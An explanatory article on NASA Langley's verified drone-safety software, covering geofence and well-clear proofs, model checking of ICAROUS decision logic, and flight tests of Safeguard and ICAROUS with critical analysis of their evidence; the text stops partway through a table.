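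The team therefore generated new C code with stricter tests. Where the exact algorithm checks whether the determinant is at most zero, the code checks whether it is at most −e or greater than e, where e is a proven bound on the rounding error. If neither is true, the code returns a warning. The team proved that whenever the code gives an answer, it matches the answer from exact arithmetic. The range of values that triggers a warning is very small. For horizontal coordinates between −1,000 and 1,000, the proven error in subtracting two of them is below 4 × 10⁻¹². A guard that uses this code still needs a rule for handling the warning, and the cautious choice is to treat it as a breach.

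It is less clear which aircraft this proof covers. *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems*, by Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues, describes the geofence test in ICAROUS as ray casting. A proof about winding-number code does not carry over to ray-casting code.

### Keeping well clear of other aircraft

ICAROUS avoids other aircraft with a library called DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems). NASA notes that DO-365, a US standard for detect and avoid, includes DAIDALUS in an appendix. Pilots have long had a duty to stay "well clear" of each other. They can judge this by eye, but software needs a definition, which Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues supply in *DAIDALUS*.

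Let s be the aircraft's horizontal position relative to the other aircraft (the intruder), v its relative horizontal velocity and h the difference in altitude. With the default settings, D is 4,000 feet and the two aircraft are in violation if both of these hold:

**‖s‖ ≤ D, or (d ≤ D and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 35 seconds)**

**|h| ≤ 450 feet**

Here d = ‖s + tv‖ is the distance at which the two aircraft would pass if both flew straight on, and t = −(s·v)/‖v‖² is the time until they are closest. While the aircraft are closing, τ = (D² − ‖s‖²)/(s·v) approximates the time left before they come within D of each other. An optional condition on the time until they reach the same altitude has no effect at its default setting of zero.

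Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are 20,000 feet apart and flying straight at each other, each at 200 feet per second. Then τ is 48 seconds and they are still well clear. About 12 seconds later, at roughly 15,060 feet, τ falls to 35 and the violation begins, 38 seconds before they would collide. If their paths were 5,000 feet apart sideways, they could pass each other without a violation. These distances suit large drones, and users can change them. In flight tests with small drones, ICAROUS used a cylinder with a 12-metre radius.

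DAIDALUS helps the aircraft stay well clear by returning bands, which are ranges of track (direction over the ground), ground speed and vertical speed that would lead to a violation within a set lookahead time. Balachandran and colleagues also list altitude among the manoeuvres it offers. For the track bands, the algorithm works outwards from the current track in 1-degree steps. At each step it predicts a turn at 3 degrees per second followed by straight flight, and checks that path against every other aircraft, assuming each will fly straight.

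In the head-on example, at 20,000 feet, the band extends about 25 degrees to either side. If the aircraft turns 27 degrees, the predicted passing distance is about 4,250 feet, which is enough.

When every manoeuvre in the range leads to a violation, or a violation has already begun, DAIDALUS looks for the earliest time at which some manoeuvre would restore well-clear status while keeping a smaller minimum separation until then. If it finds none within the lookahead time, it marks the whole range as conflict, which means that no manoeuvre the algorithm considers can recover from that state.

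Muñoz and colleagues proved in PVS that the algorithm marks a track step as a conflict exactly when flying it would cause a loss of well clear with another aircraft before the lookahead time. Langley's researchers also proved that, under the definition of well clear, two aircraft flying straight are in violation during at most one unbroken stretch of time. Without this property, an alert could stop and start again even though neither aircraft had changed course. The panel choosing an official definition considered this and a few similar properties necessary, which helped it eliminate two of the three candidates before anyone had written the flight software.

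The original team relied on testing to check the code. They ran the PVS definitions and the Java and C++ programs on 95 deliberately difficult encounters, which averaged 180 time steps each. To compare bands, they sampled 400 random points in each one and counted two bands as different if more than 1% of the points disagreed. The bands differed at fewer than 0.1% of the time steps. The programs therefore match the definitions closely on encounters like these, but the tests don't prove that they always do.

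In *A Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts*, Bernardes Fernandes Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues (2023) later supplied a proof for the module that defines well clear and predicts violations. They split its definitions into six cases, by whether the aircraft were separating, closing or holding their distance, and generated C code for each. They then proved a limit on how far rounding can shift the results, and proved that no number grows too large for the computer to store. The C code is new and separate from the Java and C++ programs, and the module does not include the bands.

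### Joining verified parts

Two algorithms can each be correct and still give bad results together. ICAROUS has monitors that detect conflicts, resolvers that compute ways out, and decision logic that chooses among them and overrides the mission until all conflicts are resolved. Balachandran and colleagues explain that a simple avoidance manoeuvre is guaranteed to prevent only the conflict it was computed for. The 27-degree turn in the example could therefore take the aircraft into a no-fly zone even though the theorem about track bands is true.

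In the version described, the decision logic is a set of state machines, one for each phase of flight from take-off to landing. They are written in PLEXIL, a NASA language for plans that a program called a plan execution engine carries out. PLEXIL has a formally specified semantics, a set of mathematical rules that determine what the engine does next for any plan and situation. Engineers can build the engine to follow these rules and use them to work out how it will execute a plan. But the rules do not ensure that the plan itself is good. If a programmer gives landing a higher priority than avoiding traffic, the engine will land the drone even if that puts it in front of another aircraft.

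### Checking the decision logic with Spin

In their 2024 paper *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, Humphrey and Muñoz examined the assembled decision logic directly. By then it ran on a component called the Event Manager. Each action, such as taking off, has a trigger and a handler, and the Event Manager runs the highest-priority handler whose trigger has fired.

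The study began with a known fault in which the handler that starts the flight plan never ran after take-off. The developers had added code to run the handler manually.

Humphrey and Muñoz modelled the logic in Spin, a model checker. Where PVS needs a person to guide a proof, Spin searches every state that a finite model can reach. If a requirement fails, it returns the sequence of steps that led to the failure. They wrote eight requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always, eventually or never happen:

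| Requirement | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The mission eventually enters its flight phase | Failed: no code ever recorded the start of that phase | Record it when the take-off handler ends |
| The logic sends the flight plan exactly once | Failed: the handler kept restarting and resending it | Send the plan only when the handler starts, then keep the handler running |
| The flight plan is switched on and later off | Failed: landing interrupted the handler, which skipped its closing step | Run the closing step before marking the handler as done |
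| Guidance reaches the end of the plan | Held | |
| The software registers a landing, but not before the plan ends | Held | |
| Landing takes at least one time step | Held | |
| The drone reaches waypoint 4 and later waypoint 5 | Held | |
| The drone does not reach waypoint 5 before waypoint 4 | Held | |

Repairing the first failure let the model run far enough to expose the second, and repairing the second exposed the third. With only the first repair, the drone would have entered its flight phase and then kept resending its flight plan.

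The team put the repairs into an experimental version of the real code and removed the manual workaround. This version passed 43 of the project's 44 integration tests. The failed test was one of nine that check interactions with the traffic monitor, which the model did not include.

This result is useful for debugging, but it falls far short of proving that ICAROUS is safe. The model contains no traffic or geofences, so none of the eight requirements concerns staying inside a fence or clear of another aircraft. Its plan length is fixed at six, and it allows one to three time steps per waypoint. Even at that size, Spin could not finish checking versions of the last two requirements that covered every waypoint, because checking time can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

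The model also represents the simulation version of ICAROUS, in which one program runs the components in a fixed order. On a real drone, the components run in parallel and exchange messages whose order can vary. Humphrey and Muñoz report that this variation occasionally makes integration tests fail. They chose Spin because it is good at finding such faults, but left looking for them to later work.

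### What the proofs take for granted

All these theorems take their input data as given. The polygon proof guarantees the right answer for the coordinates the receiver reports, which may be several metres from the drone's actual position. In *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle describe a later update that allows for sensor error, but any such method still needs an estimate of how large the errors are.

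If the aircraft supplies its airspeed and heading, DAIDALUS calculates the current wind and uses it in its predictions, but the model doesn't account for a gust halfway through a turn.

The proof also does not cover an aircraft that flies differently from its description. In the head-on example, an aircraft that turned at half the assumed rate would pass the other at about 3,830 feet after the 27-degree turn, violating the 4,000-foot limit, even though the algorithm had correctly marked that track as free. The same can happen if the intruder turns. According to NASA's *A Brief Introduction* to ICAROUS, its path planner also assumes that intruders keep a constant velocity.

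The theorems don't cover the fallback either. ICAROUS depends on a separate autopilot to fly its avoidance manoeuvres, and that autopilot may itself be unverified. Safeguard sends its termination signal to a separate mechanism, such as a parachute or a motor cut-off. If that mechanism jams, the drone flies across the boundary even though the software correctly detected it.

The designers therefore test and simulate the software as well as proving properties of it. Balachandran and colleagues argue that once the algorithms are proved correct under stated assumptions, testers can concentrate on whether those assumptions are realistic. This division of labour is sensible, but it works only for assumptions that someone has thought to write down. The traffic test that failed after the Spin repairs shows why the whole system still needs testing.

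For Safeguard, Young and colleagues ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a flight many times with randomly varied inputs, on every function they had formally verified. They varied the input errors and simulated other failures. They also added a second positioning system, independent of GPS, so that Safeguard would rely less on a single source of position. But a simulator uses its own model of the vehicle. If the real drone glides further after a motor cut than that model predicts, it can come down outside the fence even if all the proofs and simulations succeed.

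## Flight tests of Safeguard, a geofence that can end the flight

The proofs and simulations do not show whether a real drone lands where the model predicts after its motors stop. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center flew Safeguard on several kinds of drone from about 2015, but they published measurements of only two falls.

Many drones have a geofence in their autopilot software. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues argue that such a geofence shares its sensors, processor and operating system with the autopilot, so a fault in one can disable both. They cite an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter that stopped responding to commands during a test in August 2010 and entered protected airspace around Washington.

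### A separate box with two output lines

Safeguard is a box with its own battery, processor and positioning system, and it needs nothing from the autopilot in flight. The separate battery protects it from the kind of electrical fault that disabled Auto GCAS before the 2023 crash at Osan. Safeguard's main position source combines a GPS receiver with inertial sensors and an altimeter. Buildings can block or reflect GPS signals, so Langley used Locata, a network of small, short-range ground transmitters, as the second source.

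Before take-off, the operator loads the corner coordinates of one stay-in region and any stay-out regions, the altitude limits, and a few numbers that describe how the drone flies. An error in a corner would move the fence, and no later step would correct it. Young and colleagues therefore handle these data under the standards for navigation databases on commercial aircraft.

Safeguard has two output lines. The warning line normally goes to the autopilot, or to decision software such as ICAROUS, which can still steer the drone away. The terminate line goes to an independent mechanism that ends the flight, for example by cutting power to the motors. Both lines start in a "violation" state and change to "compliant" only once Safeguard has enough data to establish that the drone is within its limits, so the drone cannot take off before then.

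The version of Safeguard that Langley prepared for a drone competition ended the flight if either of its two position sources failed or if the two disagreed too much. Auto GCAS follows the opposite rule because a false pull-up can endanger a pilot. Nobody is on board a drone, so Safeguard's designers could accept losing the aircraft rather than let it fly on with its position unknown.

### How far a drone travels after its motors stop

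Safeguard computes three boundaries for each region. The hard boundary is the fence. The terminate boundary lies on the drone's side at a distance ε from the fence, where ε is the farthest the drone can travel after termination. The warning boundary lies at a distance ρε from the fence, where the operator chooses ρ to be greater than 1. A drone is in a recoverable state while it is at least ε from the fence.

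A simplified calculation shows the distances involved. Suppose the drone is flying level at speed v and height h, the motors stop at once, and there is no air resistance. Then

**ε = v √(2h/g)**

The square root is the time the fall takes, which is about 2.5 seconds from 30 metres. With ρ set to 1.5 for illustration, the boundaries lie at these distances from the fence:

| Speed | Terminate boundary, 30 m height | Warning boundary, 30 m height | Terminate boundary, 120 m height |
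|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 5 m | 7 m | 10 m |
| 6 m/s | 15 m | 22 m | 30 m |
| 8 m/s | 20 m | 30 m | 40 m |

The last column is close to the 400-foot ceiling for small commercial drones in the United States. A drone that needs to work near a fence therefore has to fly low or slowly.

If the drone flies straight at the fence without slowing down, the time between warning and termination is (ρ − 1) times the duration of the fall. At a height of 30 metres with ρ = 1.5, that is 1.2 seconds at any speed. An autopilot can react in that time, but a remote pilot might not. If the drone brakes, both boundaries move back towards the fence, which gives it more room.

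Wind also affects how far the drone travels as it falls. For a drone flying towards the downwind fence at 2 metres per second, with a 15-knot wind (7.7 metres per second) behind it, ε is 5 metres without air resistance. If the drone moved at the wind's full speed from the moment the motors stopped, it would land 19 metres away. The drone takes time to pick up speed, which shortens that distance, but air resistance also slows its fall and gives the wind longer to push it.

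The first prototype calculated ε from the drone's mass, wing area and lift and drag coefficients, but did not use measured wind. In 2017, Young and colleagues still listed wind as unfinished work. They were considering whether to assume the worst wind speed and direction in the forecast or to forbid take-off above a set wind speed. Either would be safe if the forecast were right, but assuming the worst wind would shrink the usable area on most days.

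### When coming down inside the fence is not acceptable

Safeguard assumes that coming down inside the fence is always acceptable. In their 2016 design paper, Young and colleagues argue that the danger of losing an unmanned aircraft lies in what it hits, so the loss is not in itself a catastrophe. If a reliable fence keeps the drone over an area with few people or buildings, regulators can relax the standards for everything else on board. The argument comes from a study of a 1,000-pound unmanned helicopter for farm work, and it is convincing for flights over empty fields.

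Ending the flight is much harder to justify over a street than over a field. The two drones that Langley dropped reached about 60 kilometres per hour, and a drone of several kilograms at that speed can badly injure someone. A false termination over a crowd would also create a danger that did not exist before, whereas over a field the operator would only lose a drone. Safeguard has no information about what is below the drone and does not choose between ways of ending the flight. NASA's later work on choosing contingencies automatically addresses that problem.

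Dill and colleagues suggest that operations near people may require a parachute as well as a power cut. A parachute softens the impact but slows the descent, so the drone drifts farther in the wind. If the parachute lowers the drone at 5 metres per second, the descent from 30 metres takes 6 seconds, and a 15-knot wind can carry the drone 46 metres. The terminate boundary would have to be at least that far from the fence, which leaves no usable space in a small area.

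Fixed-wing aircraft present another difficulty because they glide. One that travels 10 metres forward for every metre of height lost would cover 300 metres from a height of 30 metres. To bring such aircraft down quickly, Young and colleagues propose forcing the ailerons to opposite extremes and the rudder hard over. The mechanism would have to move those surfaces without using the autopilot or its wiring, which is harder than cutting a cable.

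### Software process and simulation

Langley developed Safeguard's software to NASA's Class B standard, which covers mission-critical software for uncrewed space flights. The standard calls for detailed written requirements, a risk assessment, and extensive verification and quality checks, which is unusual for a research prototype. Dill and colleagues describe the work as similar but not identical to what DO-178C, the civil aircraft software standard, requires. The work therefore supports a future certification case but does not replace one. The Class B process also covered only the software, and several of the prototype's hardware parts were ordinary commercial products with no reliability estimates.

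In one Monte Carlo simulation with one stay-in region and three stay-out regions, Safeguard's functions correctly classified all 1,000,000 random points. At 95% confidence, the error rate for points drawn the same way is below about 3 in a million. However, random points rarely fall very close to an edge.

A second set of tests used 500 polygons with 200 points each and compared the code with the formal definitions behind the proofs. Where the two disagreed about a point, the team checked that the point lay very close to an edge. Both sets of tests checked whether Safeguard can determine if a point is inside or outside a polygon, but not whether ε is large enough, which depends on how a particular drone falls.

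### Flights over the Langley campus

The first prototype flew on several rotorcraft with different autopilots, and its terminate line cut the motor power. Young and colleagues call these flights successful and report both avoidance manoeuvres and terminations, but they do not give the number of flights or how far the drones fell.

In one series of tests described in the 2017 results, an eight-rotor drone flew over a rectangular stay-in region on the Langley campus. Safeguard recorded its outputs, but nothing on the drone responded to them, so the drone could cross the same boundary "numerous" times at different speeds and trigger every output state. Young and colleagues found no false alarms or missed detections.

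This shows that the software changed state where its design required, but not that the terminate signals came early enough. The drone kept flying after each signal, so the tests did not show where it would have landed. The recordings would not have revealed an ε that was 5 metres too short.

A second series took place above a street, with stay-out regions over the buildings and intersections. The flight plan sent the drone about 200 metres along the street at a height of 30 metres and a speed of 8 metres per second, straight at a stay-out region over an intersection. When warned, the autopilot was to perform a "bounce", stopping the drone and backing it away from the boundary.

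The drone bounced three times. After each bounce, the autopilot resumed the same flight plan and flew toward the same intersection again. The second and third approaches were slower, so the warnings came closer to the stay-out region, as the formula for ε predicts. The warnings worked, but Safeguard can only warn or terminate the flight, so a person or another program has to change the plan to prevent repeated approaches.

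The team then simulated an autopilot failure. The drone flew the same route, but the autopilot did not respond to the warning. When the drone reached the terminate boundary, Safeguard triggered an automatic landing, and the drone stayed out of the forbidden region.

The landing spared the drone, and the team made the same substitution in many other flights. In others, they left the terminate line unconnected. Saving equipment was sensible, but it changed what the tests could show. A controlled landing needs working motors and flight controls, so the simulated failure left intact part of the control system that a real failure might disable. ε is also sized for a falling drone, and a drone that lands under power follows a different path.

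### Fixed-wing flights

Multirotor flights had tested Safeguard only up to about 10 metres per second. To test it at higher speeds, Glaab, Dolph and colleagues put it on a Tempest, an electric aircraft with a wingspan of about 3 metres (*Small Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Testing of Enabling Vehicle Technologies*, 2018). Most of the campaign's 53 flights tested radio links and cameras. Safeguard flew on only two, without any connection to the autopilot.

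The team drew a small stay-in region with an irregular outline so that the aircraft would cross its edges at many angles. Safeguard correctly classified all 1,410 in-flight positions on the first flight and all 1,370 on the second. The closest position on the first flight was 15 centimetres from the boundary.

"Correctly" means that the answer matched the position Safeguard had recorded. GPS errors are often larger than 15 centimetres, so an aircraft that close to the boundary may actually have been on the other side. The result supports the inside-or-outside function, which a proof had already supported more strongly, but it does not check the positioning.

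The flights showed little about termination. At the aircraft's usual 19 metres per second and a height of 200 metres, the drag-free formula gives an ε of about 120 metres, and the region was too small to show the change from safe to warning to terminate at that speed. The sequence appeared only briefly, for example as the aircraft slowed and descended to land. Safeguard also updated only once a second, so the buffers would have to include the distance flown between updates, which is 25 metres at 25 metres per second. Glaab and colleagues left fixed-wing terminations to later tests.

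### Two drones that fell

The best evidence on ε came from preparations for a competition. NASA planned to have small businesses fly autonomous drones over a 50-by-50-metre mock disaster site, with Safeguard containing each drone and recording its path for scoring. At the first venue, a stadium in Hampton, Virginia, the fence came within about 27 metres of the search area, so the organisers needed to know how far a drone would travel as it fell.

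*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes 48 flights totalling four hours. The team built a small interface box that fired an explosive wire cutter to sever the motor power cable when Safeguard sent the terminate signal. They tested this in stages. The signal only switched on a light on six flights, cut a spare wire on two, and stopped the motors on the last two.

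In the first live test, a six-rotor Tarot X6 was supposed to search the square and then fly toward the southwest boundary. Instead, when the operator switched it to automatic flight, it surged upwards, went into an emergency landing mode that did not hold position, and drifted west on the wind. The safety pilot was trying to regain control when Safeguard cut the power, and the drone came down inside the fence.

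This accident is more informative than the planned test would have been, because the fault was real and nobody had chosen the drone's path. It also shows the danger of using a landing as the fallback. The drone was 39 metres up, sinking at 2.5 metres per second and drifting at 4.5 metres per second. At those speeds it would have travelled about 70 metres horizontally before touching down, well past the fence, but with the motors off it travelled only about 17 metres.

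For the second test, the team used the Tarot's data to predict where a DJI S1000 would land and put a net there. The S1000 completed its search and flew toward the boundary, Safeguard cut the power, and the drone fell into the net. According to NASA, the team prepared for a deliberate breach in part by adjusting the drone's speed for the wind so that they could estimate where it would crash.

| | Tarot X6 | DJI S1000 |
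|---|---|---|
| Height at termination | 39 m | 28.5 m |
| Speed over the ground | 4.2 m/s | 4.9 m/s |
| Estimated wind | 8 knots | 6 knots |
| Distance without air resistance | 11 m | 12 m |
| Distance travelled | about 17 m | 15 m |

The Tarot's final distance is an estimate, because the impact cut Safeguard's power and destroyed the last part of the recording. Both drones travelled further than the simple formula predicts, by about 6 and 3 metres.

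By then, Safeguard's calculation added four terms. The first was how far the drone would travel in a fall, starting from slightly above its current speed to allow for a last burst of acceleration. The others were the navigation error, a landing buffer set by the operator, and a small allowance for smoothing the fence's edges. On the Tarot flight, the landing buffer was zero and the acceleration setting was 2 metres per second squared. Geuther and colleagues calculate that matching the real fall would have required a horizontal acceleration setting of 4.

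The first term was therefore about 3 metres too short. The Tarot still came down inside the fence, either because the other terms covered the gap or because it was approaching the fence at an angle. An error of that size shows why the recording-only flights could not establish whether ε was right.

The team attributed the extra distance to wind, drag and lift from propellers still slowing down. Scaled to a fall from 30 metres, the extra distance averaged 0.57 metres per knot of wind. At the competition's wind limit of 15 knots, that gave 8.6 metres, which the team rounded up to a landing buffer of 10 metres.

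Dividing the whole 3-metre excess by the wind speed is questionable. The S1000 was flying at 4.9 metres per second with a tailwind of about 3.1, so if the wind estimate is right, the air could not have been pushing it forwards. Its fall took about 3 seconds, compared with 2.4 without air resistance, and at 4.9 metres per second the extra time accounts for nearly all of the excess. The resulting figure is a poor guide to what happens when the wind is much faster than the drone.

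A second method supports the buffer better. The team fitted a drift model, which includes drag, to the two falls. At 15 knots, it predicted distances of 20 metres for the Tarot and 18 for the S1000. In a Monte Carlo simulation that varied the drag by 20% and the wind by 2 knots either way, the longest distance was 22.5 metres, which is 10.1 more than the drag-free distance. The 10-metre buffer almost covers this worst case, and the acceleration setting adds a margin of about 3 metres. However, the model assumes a steady fall, and Geuther and colleagues acknowledge that this does not describe a drone that has just lost power.

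For an aircraft flying at 5 metres per second and a height of 30 metres, the recommended settings put the terminate boundary about 26 metres from the fence, not counting navigation error. At the stadium, that would have left one metre between the search area and the point where Safeguard would automatically crash the aircraft. The competition had meanwhile moved to a speedway, where the distance was about 40 metres. NASA then postponed the event, and flights at the new settings had yet to take place.

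The competition version also took both of its position readings from GPS. Having two receivers helps if one breaks, but interference can affect both at once. Position errors were several times larger when the antennas sat on a tray under the drone than when they had a clear view of the sky.

### How many times Safeguard met a boundary

The published accounts do not give a total, and some give no number at all:

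| Tests | Effect of the terminate signal | Encounters reported |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype | Power cut | No number |
| Campus, recording only | None | "Numerous" crossings |
| Campus, street flights | Landing | 3 warnings, 1 termination |
| Fixed-wing | None | Repeated crossings on 2 flights |
| Competition, rehearsals | Light or spare wire | 8 terminations signalled |
| Competition, live | Power cut | 2 terminations |

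In the encounters reported with a definite number, Safeguard issued three warnings and eleven terminate signals, all apparently correct. A system that failed 24% of the time would still get eleven right in a row about once in twenty attempts. Only two of the eleven tested the whole sequence from detection to reaching the ground, both with multirotors in winds of 8 knots or less. These flights are good evidence that the parts work together, but there are far too few to estimate how often Safeguard would fail.

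The evidence on nuisance interventions is also limited. Flights inside the competition's search area, at speeds up to 5 metres per second and heights up to 30 metres, produced few warnings and no terminations. Even if all four hours of the campaign counted as evidence, the true rate could still be as high as one false termination every 80 minutes, at 95% confidence. Operators who lose a drone with each false termination would want a much lower rate.

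### Licensing and later use

NASA patented Safeguard and has been looking for companies to produce it. A March notice on SAM Daily (2022), a site that republishes US government announcements, offers the technology for licensing and claims that it "substantially outperforms embedded geo-fences" at stopping drones from entering no-fly zones. Safeguard's independent design is a good reason to expect this, but none of the flights described here compared it with an ordinary geofence. In 2018, Glaab and colleagues were still recommending an analysis of how the two kinds of geofence can fail.

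NASA was still seeking licensees for Safeguard in April 2024. According to the notice in SAM Daily (2024), licensees cannot license the software from NASA and must write it or buy it elsewhere. A manufacturer would therefore get the design but not the code that went through the Class B process and the flight tests, and would have to produce much of the evidence from both again for its own version. Langley continued to use Safeguard in research flights with ICAROUS.

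## Flight tests of ICAROUS, which steers a drone back to its mission

ICAROUS keeps a drone flying in situations where Safeguard would end the flight. When the drone is about to enter a forbidden area or come too close to another aircraft, ICAROUS computes a path around it, has the autopilot fly that path, and then brings the drone back to its route. Langley described the concept in 2016 for flights beyond the operator's sight, with power-line inspection as the first use. ICAROUS has a harder task than Safeguard because it must work out a new fallback for each conflict instead of cutting the motors every time, and that fallback must stay safe until the drone is back on course.

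### One encounter, step by step

In a head-on encounter of a kind Langley later flew, the drone flies at 10 metres per second towards an unmanned aeroplane coming the other way at 20, on parallel tracks 500 feet (152 metres) apart. The operators have set ICAROUS to keep the two aircraft 1,000 feet apart and to act 20 seconds before they would come closer than that.

1. A receiver on the drone picks up the aeroplane's position and velocity, which the aeroplane broadcasts about once a second.
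2. The traffic monitor, DAIDALUS, predicts both paths. When the aircraft are about 880 metres apart, it finds that they will be within 1,000 feet of each other in 20 seconds, and reports a conflict.
3. The decision logic compares this conflict with any others, such as a nearby fence, and selects which to resolve first. From now on it ignores commands from the mission software.
4. DAIDALUS marks the headings that would lead to a loss of separation. ICAROUS picks a heading outside that range and sends it to the autopilot, which turns the drone.
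5. ICAROUS keeps checking whether a turn back to the route would cross one of the marked headings. Once it would not, ICAROUS commands the turn and the mission resumes.

The last step makes ICAROUS a latched guard, meaning that its intervention doesn't end as soon as the drone is clear of the conflict. Where the drone rejoins its route depends on the job. A drone inspecting a power line should return to the last section it inspected, or it will leave a gap. In the encounter tests, the drone headed for the next waypoint.

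The ordering in step 3 changed between versions. *ICAROUS*, by Consiglio, Muñoz and colleagues, describes the original design, in which a state machine triggers functions by a priority fixed in advance. Balachandran and colleagues describe the second version, in which each monitor reports a conflict along with facts such as its severity, the time left and the point of no return. The decision logic sorts the conflicts by these facts in whatever order suits the mission, so whoever sets up the mission decides whether a conflict with a fence outranks one with another aircraft.

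One heading change may be enough to resolve a single conflict. When several constraints apply at once, the decision logic can instead call a path planner, which computes a new route around geofences and moving traffic.

The original design also allowed an unverified component inside the guard, an optimiser that picks the manoeuvre best suited to the mission. It sits between the verified resolver, which computes the range of safe manoeuvres, and a verified final check. If the optimiser fails, ICAROUS falls back on a simpler manoeuvre from the resolver. This is a sensible use of run-time assurance on a small scale. But in one of the later flights, ICAROUS looked for a safe turn and found none, so the design paper's claim that a correct manoeuvre always exists is too strong.

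### Acting through the autopilot

ICAROUS runs on a separate computer and can steer the drone only through the autopilot. If the autopilot freezes, drops a message from ICAROUS or flies the wrong heading, ICAROUS's commands will not reach the motors. In the basic arrangement, the autopilot also supplies the drone's own position, so a single fault can both corrupt ICAROUS's inputs and block its outputs.

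In ICAROUS, the unverified function is the flight plan or the mission software. The autopilot is part of the fallback, so it should be as trustworthy as the rest of the guard, but the flight tests used open-source autopilots that Langley's proofs do not cover.

The design therefore uses Safeguard as a backup to ICAROUS, to end the flight if the drone stops responding. Safeguard monitors geofences but not traffic, so if the autopilot ignores a command to turn away from another aircraft, Safeguard will not act unless the drone is also approaching a boundary.

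ICAROUS also needs timely and sufficiently accurate traffic positions. It can avoid only things that are on its map or that broadcast their position. The 2016 design assumed that the area had no unexpected trees, birds or people, although Langley was working on a basic camera-based detector.

Finally, a conflict-free path has to exist, as it usually does in open sky. Barrows reports in a 2025 NASA technical publication on flight tests of path-planning automation that manoeuvres inside traffic corridors were less successful, mainly because the tighter limits left fewer ways to resolve a conflict.

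### Flights over Langley's streets

The first large campaign was part of NASA's project on managing drone traffic at low altitude. In *Testing Enabling Technologies for Safe UAS Urban Operations*, Moore, Balachandran and colleagues list 123 flights between June 2017 and March 2018, most of them along a 1.14-kilometre route over the centre's streets. ICAROUS was in use on nine of the sixteen flying days, and 74 of the flights took place on those nine days. The team started on evenings and weekends and worked up to flights over several blocks in business hours, with a safety pilot following in a vehicle. A building on the route blocked both radio links from the ground station, which is a good reason to run the safety software on board the drone.

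The team tested three contingency manoeuvres:

| Manoeuvre | Trigger | What ICAROUS commands |
|---|---|---|
| Bounce-back | Safeguard's warning | Fly backwards along the approach path |
| Auto-land | Safeguard's terminate signal | Land before reaching the forbidden area |
| Circumnavigate | ICAROUS predicts a conflict | Fly around at a safe distance, then continue to the next waypoint |

In the auto-land tests, Safeguard sent its terminate signal to ICAROUS, which commanded the autopilot to land, so even this last resort required a working autopilot.

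On 9 February 2018, ICAROUS steered the drone around two forbidden intersections on the way out and back, at 8 metres per second and a height of 40 metres. A flight on 28 March combined several hazards. The team had deliberately placed one waypoint outside the permitted area. Safeguard's warning set off a series of bounces, after which ICAROUS rejected the waypoint and went on to the next, ending the kind of repeated approach seen in the Safeguard tests.

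Later in the same flight, a second drone crossed the route. It flew at 6 metres per second at a height of 60 metres, while the drone carrying ICAROUS flew at 3 metres per second, 20 metres below. Each drone reported its position, heading and speed over a radio designed for cars, which had a range of about half a kilometre. ICAROUS had to keep the drones 12 metres apart horizontally and checked for conflicts 10 seconds ahead. It turned its drone by 90 degrees, then by 180 degrees, and then resumed the route.

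By the software's own measure, the drone avoided the other one too late. In Moore and colleagues' replay of the logged data, it was already violating its separation limit at the first of the two moments plotted. The height difference meant that the drones were never going to collide, and Moore and colleagues present the encounter as a successful avoidance.

It is hard to say how typical that was, because encounters with another drone took place only on the last day of the campaign and the paper does not report how many there were. It concludes from a visual inspection of the flight data that the onboard software "performed as expected". Balachandran and colleagues also report a test in which the other vehicle stood on the ground and the drone turned twice to get past it. These flights show that the parts can work together over real streets, which was their main purpose, but they do not provide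 a success rate.

### ISAAC, a test of keeping clear of traffic

The ICAROUS Sense and Avoid Characterization test, ISAAC, was designed to collect data on how ICAROUS avoids other aircraft. Consiglio, Duffy and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Sense and Avoid Characterization of the Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations of Unmanned Systems*. An eight-rotor DJI S1000 carrying ICAROUS met another aircraft head-on or at right angles. The other aircraft was either a Tempest, a small unmanned aeroplane, or a Cirrus SR-22 with a pilot on board, and it never gave way. ICAROUS could change the drone's heading but not its height or speed. In some flights, the team added a virtual fence on one side of the route so that the drone had to turn the other way.

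The drone received the other aircraft's position through ADS-B, the system aircraft use to broadcast their GPS position. Flight safety rules kept the planned tracks apart, so the drone and the Tempest would have passed 500 feet from each other even without an avoidance maneuver.

| Other aircraft | Closing speed, head-on | Runs | Runs that lost separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempest | 30 m/s | 16 | 0 |
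| Cirrus | 60 m/s | 26 | 16 |

In the Tempest flights, ICAROUS kept the required distance of 1,000 or 2,000 feet in every run and at every setting, and observers on the ground thought its manoeuvres were very cautious. All of these flights were in mild wind.

When the drone lost separation from the Cirrus, it came 14 to 1,000 feet inside the required distance. In the 2,000-foot runs, the team had offset the Cirrus's track by 1,000 feet, so an intrusion of 1,000 feet would mean the manoeuvre had not increased the separation. Consiglio and colleagues attribute 15 of the 16 losses of separation to the test site and to settings that did not suit an aircraft as fast as the Cirrus. Because the drone had to stay in sight of its operators, many encounters began too close to the limit, and some began inside it.

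That explanation is convincing, so those 15 runs are poor evidence against the algorithm, but they aren't evidence for it either. However, a drone on a real mission can also meet an aeroplane late, for instance after a gap in reception. The paper says elsewhere that ICAROUS manoeuvred successfully in more than 30 encounters, which is hard to reconcile with its count of 16 losses in 42 runs, since that leaves only 26.

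The settings had a clear effect. The team could have ICAROUS act a fixed time before a predicted violation (the alerting time), or widen the definition of a violation by raising the limit on τ, the estimate of time remaining in DAIDALUS's definition of well clear. They kept the sum of the two at 20 seconds. The runs suggested that alerting time mattered more, and the geometry explains why. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at closing speed V, on tracks a distance d apart. Let x be the distance still to close along the track, and let k = √(D² − d²) be the value of x at which they come within the limit D. The true time left is (x − k)/V, but

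**τ = (x² − k²)/(xV) = (1 + k/x) · (x − k)/V**

so τ is always too long, and a limit on τ trips later than the same limit on the true time. For the Cirrus, with D at 2,000 feet and d at 1,000, the warnings work out as follows:

| Alerting time | Limit on τ | Calculated warning before the aircraft are within 2,000 feet | Runs, both geometries |
|---|---|---|---|
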